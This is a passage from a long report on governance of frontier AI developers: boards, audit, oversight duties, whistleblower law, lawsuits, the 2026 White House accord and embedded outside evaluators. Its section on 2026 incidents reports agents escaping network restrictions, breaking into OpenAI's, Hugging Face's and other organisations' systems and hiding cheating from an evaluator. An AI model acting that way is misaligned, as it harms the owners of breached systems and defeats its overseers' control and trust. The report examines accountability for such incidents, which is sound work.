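These scores measure companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more in private than it publishes, or less than it promises. They gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. SaferAI had also helped one of the 12 companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. The study covers Anthropic's 2025 policy, not the February 2026 rewrite.

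A board may also have authority despite a low score. Alphabet's directors could halt a Gemini model whatever Google DeepMind's framework contains. But the framework does not specify which directors a Google DeepMind engineer should contact with a warning, or what they would do with it.

### An audit team that reports to the board

Stelling and colleagues found even less on internal audit. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0%, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. Internal audit is done by a permanent team that examines whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, rather than to senior managers.

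Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains where internal audit fits using a three-line model common in banking. The first line is the people who build and sell a product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is risk specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the first two are doing their jobs. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line, because it advises the managers who decide.

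According to Schuett, auditors could find safety procedures that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The first two functions would have mattered in the dispute over the GPT-4 approvals, because an auditor would have routinely compared Altman's account with the paperwork.

Schuett also notes that audits slow the company down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in a field with few settled methods. In other industries, studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett found no study of internal audit at AI developers.

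A stock-exchange listing does not guarantee such a team. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where the listed AGI developers trade, does not. Large listed companies usually have one anyway, mostly to check their finances. The cheapest step for an AI developer would be to have the auditors it already employs cover model safety too, and to hire a few people who can understand an evaluation report.

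### A test of whether a stop is real

Directors can have a committee, auditors and a clear right to intervene, yet never intervene. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to tell real power from nominal power. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that capacity.

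They would have each developer explain in public who inside the company can stop a model, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. Each answer must include:

- a named person who owns the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
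- a stop that the company has used, or tested with independent observers, or an honest statement that it has done neither.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which raised concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

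OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would pass about half of this test. It has a named chair, Zico Kolter, and a dated legal basis. OpenAI has reported that the committee reviewed safety results for o1, a model released in September 2024. But when a reporter asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its work. The committee could publish the number of releases it halts each year without revealing anything about the models concerned. Judging by its prospectus, Anthropic would find it hard to provide even the name that the test requires.

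The number of releases a committee has stopped can be misleading, because a committee that never stops one may be neglecting its job or may have settled every problem weeks earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give more weight to decisions that changed after someone objected. Outsiders could also learn something from a drill in which the committee orders a halt to a minor release without warning the product team, while an observer records how long the model takes to go offline and whether anyone argues.

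Three of the proposal's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, as they disclose, so they have an interest in its conclusions. They also concede that the theories they cite do not prove that their measures would work. Naming one decision owner may encourage that person to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and a public list of who can stop what would show a competitor or a government where to apply pressure. The demand for a tested stop still holds, since it takes few resources and a company can meet it on its own.

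### What directors did in the incidents of 2026

The months from July to November 2026 should have shown how these bodies work. The public record mostly shows what managers did.

Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated when they were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a United Nations scientific panel, report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A board committee that relied entirely on the engineers would have learned of the problem two months late.

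In August OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

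Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra by saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Neither that report nor Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) mentions any role for the board or the Safety and Security Committee. The Associated Press attributes the concerns to the company's researchers. There is no public record of the committee ordering any of these pauses, or asking for one and being refused.

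The public facts fit two readings. The favourable one is that managers stopped by themselves, so the committee had nothing to overrule, and that they may have been more careful because they knew it was there. Toner, who has reason to be sceptical, called taking more time "a good decision on their part" in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. She added that companies in a race improvise as they weigh the evidence, each a little differently. The less favourable reading is that outsiders cannot learn from a pause that managers chose what would happen if Altman wanted to continue.

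Halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum names, but it would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. The committee also oversees development and can require other safety measures, so it could probably have demanded a pause in testing. A clause explicitly giving it that power would remove the doubt. Such a clause would matter more if Christiano is right that companies could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, because the most dangerous decisions might then come long before any release.

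What the public mainly saw OpenAI's nonprofit board do in this period was appoint new directors, including Christiano.

The committee also had reason to ask about the people who supply its information. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The three employees OpenAI dismissed that autumn included people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). After they published a letter, the company responded with a staff memo and a public statement. A board committee could have reviewed the dismissals independently of the managers who ordered them, but there is no public sign that one did.

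Anthropic has disclosed just as little about its board's role. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search was thorough and Anthropic published the result, but not what its directors or trustees asked about the incidents or whether they changed anything. After each serious incident, either company could publish a page giving the date its directors first heard of it and what they required.

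### The legal duty to monitor

Delaware law gives directors a reason to ask such questions. The reason comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors have a duty to try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

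In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach their duty of oversight if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. The court treated both as disloyalty, so directors can be liable for damages.

For two decades almost every such claim failed early. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had dealt with food inspectors, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

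The judge in the Boeing shareholders' case applied the same reasoning in 2021, finding it plausible that the board had no proper system for hearing about safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Many safety complaints had reached managers, but the company had no routine for passing them to the board. As at Blue Bell, managers' contact with a regulator did not replace the directors' own oversight.

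Model safety looks just as central to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Delaware companies. Their boards have safety bodies, so a claim that they never set up an oversight system would probably fail. A claim that they ignored warnings is a greater danger to their directors. Directors who did nothing about the break-ins of 2026 would find it hard to defend themselves if a similar incident later caused serious harm. Under a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, officers also have a duty to monitor and to report warning signs upward, so a chief executive who kept a failed safety test from the board could face a claim too.

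Courts apply the duty of oversight mostly to breaking the law and seldom to taking business risks. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because judging business risk is the directors' job. A court might treat a lawful but reckless release the same way. California's frontier AI law has changed this somewhat. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. Breaking the framework is now illegal, which brings it closer to the Blue Bell case, but a company can still avoid a violation by weakening the framework first.

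Second, the duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company and respond to problems, but not to stop a model's release. A plaintiff also has to show what the directors looked at. The Blue Bell shareholders relied on board minutes that barely mentioned food safety. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, shareholders requesting company records generally receive only formal documents such as minutes and board papers, though a court can order more if the company has not kept them. Directors who question managers by telephone and keep no record may be doing their job, but they will have trouble proving it.

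## Enforcement by staff, auditors, courts and governments

Shareholders must learn of a warning before they can sue directors for ignoring it. Employees usually know first, but the company can penalize them for speaking out. Auditors, courts, attorneys general and regulators can also press an AGI developer to follow its own rules, but few of them can both see what happens inside the company and force it to change.

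| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can force | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Almost everything in their own area | Nothing directly; they can report, publish or quit | Leaks ended OpenAI's exit terms in 2024 |
| Outside assessors | What their contract allows | Nothing | OpenAI's pilot of November 2026 |
| Private plaintiffs | Documents and sworn testimony, if a judge lets the case proceed | Damages and court orders, if they win | *Musk v. OpenAI* |
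| State attorneys general | Any relevant records they demand | Conditions in return for consent; court orders | The California memorandum of 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Any relevant records it demands | An order on future conduct; fines mainly for breaking one | Facebook in 2019 |
| EU AI Office | Companies' risk reports, and the models | Changes, withdrawal from the market, fines | Its powers date only from August 2026 |
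| US Commerce Department | What companies and other agencies tell it | A stop to foreigners' access | Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |

### Employees who speak up

Within a week of Vox's report in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the exit terms that put departing employees' shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, had expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from their promise never to criticise the company. The rest had agreements in which OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

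That July, according to *The Washington Post*, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that other clauses made OpenAI staff give up any reward for reporting to regulators and get the company's consent before giving federal authorities confidential information. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports. In 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over similar agreements.

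Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven came from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after those channels had failed. Companies will find the last request hardest to accept, because employees would judge for themselves when the channels had failed.

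California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and meets some of the letter's requests. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly.

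If the company punishes her and she sues, she only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same even without the report.

SB 53 does not protect many of the people who might see something wrong. An engineer outside the safety teams who finds a falsified test does not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported illegal conduct to the authorities. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to the press, which is how the public learned of OpenAI's exit terms.

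No employee is publicly known to have brought a retaliation claim under the law. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 look like natural candidates to bring one. If they had raised their concerns with someone on the law's list, OpenAI would carry the heavier burden of proof, but part of their complaint concerns work with outside researchers, who are not on the list. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports he receives, which should show whether anyone uses the law.

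The best comparison of companies on this point is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that called for a pause in training the most powerful models in 2023. Seven experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators under that heading concern whistleblowing, so readers can learn fairly little about boards from the grades.

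Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that their reporting systems work. The panel also judged that several companies had not followed their policies, most clearly Meta, which was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. In 2025 Meta had persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her unflattering memoir.

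Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The grades predate the Hugging Face break-in, the three dismissals and Anthropic's Founder LLC, any of which could have changed them.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman was the most ambitious private attempt to enforce an AI developer's charitable mission. He sought to undo the for-profit conversion, remove both men and, according to SFist, win between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages. The trial put Murati's testimony and Altman's investments on the public record, but it produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

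On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have ignored its finding, but she agreed with it. She dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. His claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its mission failed for the same reason. Whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law while raising money remained undecided.

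Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said he was preparing an appeal. Engadget reports that the judge told him she would dismiss one "on the spot", but appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit, which usually takes a year or more. Musk seems unlikely to win there, because appeal judges seldom overturn findings of fact, and when he knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. If he won, he would most likely get another trial rather than an order against OpenAI.

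Musk might have lost even if he had sued in time, because donors generally have no say over a gift once they make it. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's charitable trust claim could go either way, since it was unclear whether his donations had created a trust he could enforce.

California law lets a charity's current directors and officers sue over a breach of its charitable trust, along with the attorney general and anyone he authorises to sue in his place. A court would first have to decide that this rule covers OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation. If it does, Kolter or Christiano could each sue the Foundation's other directors without needing any of their votes. Toner and McCauley gave up that option when they left the board in 2023. California gives the attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable assets, whereas Musk, a private plaintiff, had about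 three.

The lawsuit also let OpenAI demand documents from its critics. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, and asked who funded them. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. Courts allow such requests, but a group with a few staff has to find a lawyer to respond, and others may decide that criticism is not worth the trouble.

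### Attorneys general and the FTC

If OpenAI broke the California memorandum, Bonta would have to take the company to court. He could rely on the signed agreement and on his ordinary powers over charities, which let him demand records, question witnesses under oath and ask a judge to remove directors. Some terms would be easy to enforce because a judge could easily tell whether they had been broken, such as the requirement that the Foundation give 21 days' notice of a plan to move out of California.

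Compliance with other terms is a matter of degree. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the memorandum requires the Foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a few part-time directors and their helpers are enough. Unwinding the restructuring is hardly a credible threat now that investors have valued the company at $852 billion.

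The agreement also helps protect OpenAI from private lawsuits. Gonzalez Rogers was reluctant to undo what the attorneys general had negotiated, according to Engadget, so a plaintiff who challenges OpenAI's structure has to argue against the two states' agreement as well as the company.

Bonta's office announced in September 2026 that it was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In mid-November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state sued OpenAI. Bonta called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations. If the figure of 80 is accurate, it far exceeds the several other incidents OpenAI disclosed after the break-in.

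Such a case would be hard to bring under SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was at Hugging Face. The law's definition of an incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to hide cheating from an evaluator, according to the United Nations panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, but lawyers for OpenAI would answer that this happened during tests. The state might have a stronger case under consumer law, or if it could show that the company had not followed its own published framework.

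After the break-in, OpenAI wrote to California's governor and asked for a stronger SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the company for keeping its own reforms voluntary in the meantime.

On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as part of a wider investigation into whether AI companies put consumers at risk. The agency can obtain a great deal of information this way, but for a first deception it can usually obtain only an order about future conduct. Facebook, for example, paid a fine only after it had broken such an order.

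### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump, under the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Pichai signed for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised four layers of control:

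1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

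The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Trump described it as "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet to agree on standards. The text, much of which is reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

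A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promise to consumers as deception. Investors might sue a listed company that announced a board committee but never set it up.

The promise of a board committee goes further than Nasdaq's rules, which don't require any company to have a safety committee. How much it changes depends on what "independent" means, and the accord appears to offer no test. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee of two outside directors. OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so it is debatable whether it fulfils a promise made by the company. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, and at Meta, the members of any committee would owe their board seats to the man they were supposed to check.

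Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the company

The most visible result of the accord so far is at OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four outside organisations whose staff would work inside it, and linked the programme to its commitments under the accord. Altman had promised more in September, when he said OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

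The four organisations have different tasks:

- Apollo Research studies whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce reviews the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training a model.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more of a research partner than an auditor.

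According to ITPro, assessors may get access to model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot and promises insights for the public as well as the company.

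Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this falls well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that each assessor has a narrow remit, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

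That last rule removes much of the value of embedding outsiders, because an employee with something to report about her managers is unlikely to want them told first. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. An AI developer has good reasons for some limits, since every outsider with broad access is another person who could leak or steal a model.

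The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He suspected a retreat, however, because the company credited the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge. The six-week pilot is not permanent, but the fairer test is whether the next contract widens the assessors' access. The same questions about Slack, unapproved employees and how long the evaluators may stay apply to Anthropic's programme.

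Assessors cannot stop a release, whatever they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this is true across the industry, where independent evaluators can examine models and give warnings but companies make the decisions. They propose giving outsiders the power to stop a release in steps. A company would first publish who inside it can stop a model, then sign a contract that lets an outsider stop one, and finally a law would make the arrangement permanent. OpenAI could take a shorter route, because its Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release. If the four organisations sent their reports directly to Kolter, someone with authority would hear bad news without management's editing.

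### Who checks the auditors

A company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one or decline to rehire a strict one. Toner told WBOI in September that auditors who work on a voluntary basis are "a little bit at the mercy of the company", and that the government should at least certify them. Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

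State lawmakers have started to write rules for outside checks on AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which the Future of Life Institute's panel counted among the "real levers for accountability", as long as the state enforces the law and does not let it become a box-ticking exercise. California legislators introduced two related bills in 2025. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to complain about them. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and its original version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm.

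SB 813's trade makes some sense because it gives companies an incentive to accept inspection, which a plain mandate does not. But that incentive would disadvantage people harmed by a certified model, and certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. A register is more modest and could go wrong in fewer ways.

### What the European code asks of boards

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed official guidance on who inside a company should answer for risk. Companies sign it voluntarily, as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that signs must assign four kinds of responsibility:

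- oversight, for example by a risk committee of the board;
- ownership, by the executives who run the work that creates the risk;
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer who does not run product development;
- assurance, by internal auditors or outside assessors.

This is roughly the three-line model that Schuett recommends, with the board above it. Companies must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. One sign of a healthy risk culture, according to the code, is that the company tells employees about its whistleblowing policy every year.

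OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The AI Office also takes anonymous tips. Companies submit their frameworks and risk reports to the office but have to publish summaries at most.

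### A stop within days

The fastest outside intervention of 2026 relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than on an AI law. The US Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June. According to the Future of Life Institute, the department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 within days of the model's public release. The news agency AFP, in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, reported that soon afterwards OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, before launching it publicly on 9 July.

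The episode shows that a government can halt a model quickly. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and officials using them do not have to consider whether the developer followed its own safety rules. A government could also use such a power against a company it disliked, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

### Whether companies can govern themselves

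Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024, from evidence at one company, that self-governance could not withstand profit incentives. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's panel found the same pattern across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. The panel concluded that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". In a smaller example involving its evaluators, OpenAI delivered much less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

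Companies have a serious argument against relying on outside enforcement. If danger can arise within days, and inside a company's own research systems, only people in the company can respond in time. On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Even people who trust the companies less than the administration does can see problems with outside enforcement. The courts took more than two years to decide that Musk had sued too late. California's legislators wrote a definition of loss of control in 2025 that seems not to fit the best-known case of 2026. OpenAI's managers paused training themselves while the state was still investigating.

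This is a strong argument against relying on officials to judge each model, but a much weaker one for leaving companies alone, because the people who can respond in time are also under pressure not to. Even when one manager decides to pause, outsiders have no remedy if the next one does not.

Some laws avoid the problem of speed by leaving the technical judgment to the company and making its own rules harder to abandon. SB 53 partly does this by penalising developers that break their own frameworks, but a developer that weakens its framework has 30 days after the change to publish the new version and its reasons. If the law required notice before a weaker version took effect, staff, investors and the attorney general could object first. Legislators could write such a rule without knowing which tests are best, and it would not go out of date with the next model. It would need an exception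 for real emergencies, which companies might overuse.

Small AI companies fear that the large ones want regulation to protect their lead. Toner replied on WBOI that lawmakers can put the heaviest duties on the few developers at the frontier and leave everyone else room to catch up. SB 53, for example, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A broad federal law remains unlikely soon. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. Wiblin sees signs that narrower measures, including whistleblower protection for AI staff and mandatory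 incident reports to Congress, might reach those numbers.

Of these, whistleblower protection would probably help enforcement the most, because the FTC and Bonta can demand almost any document but first have to know that it exists.
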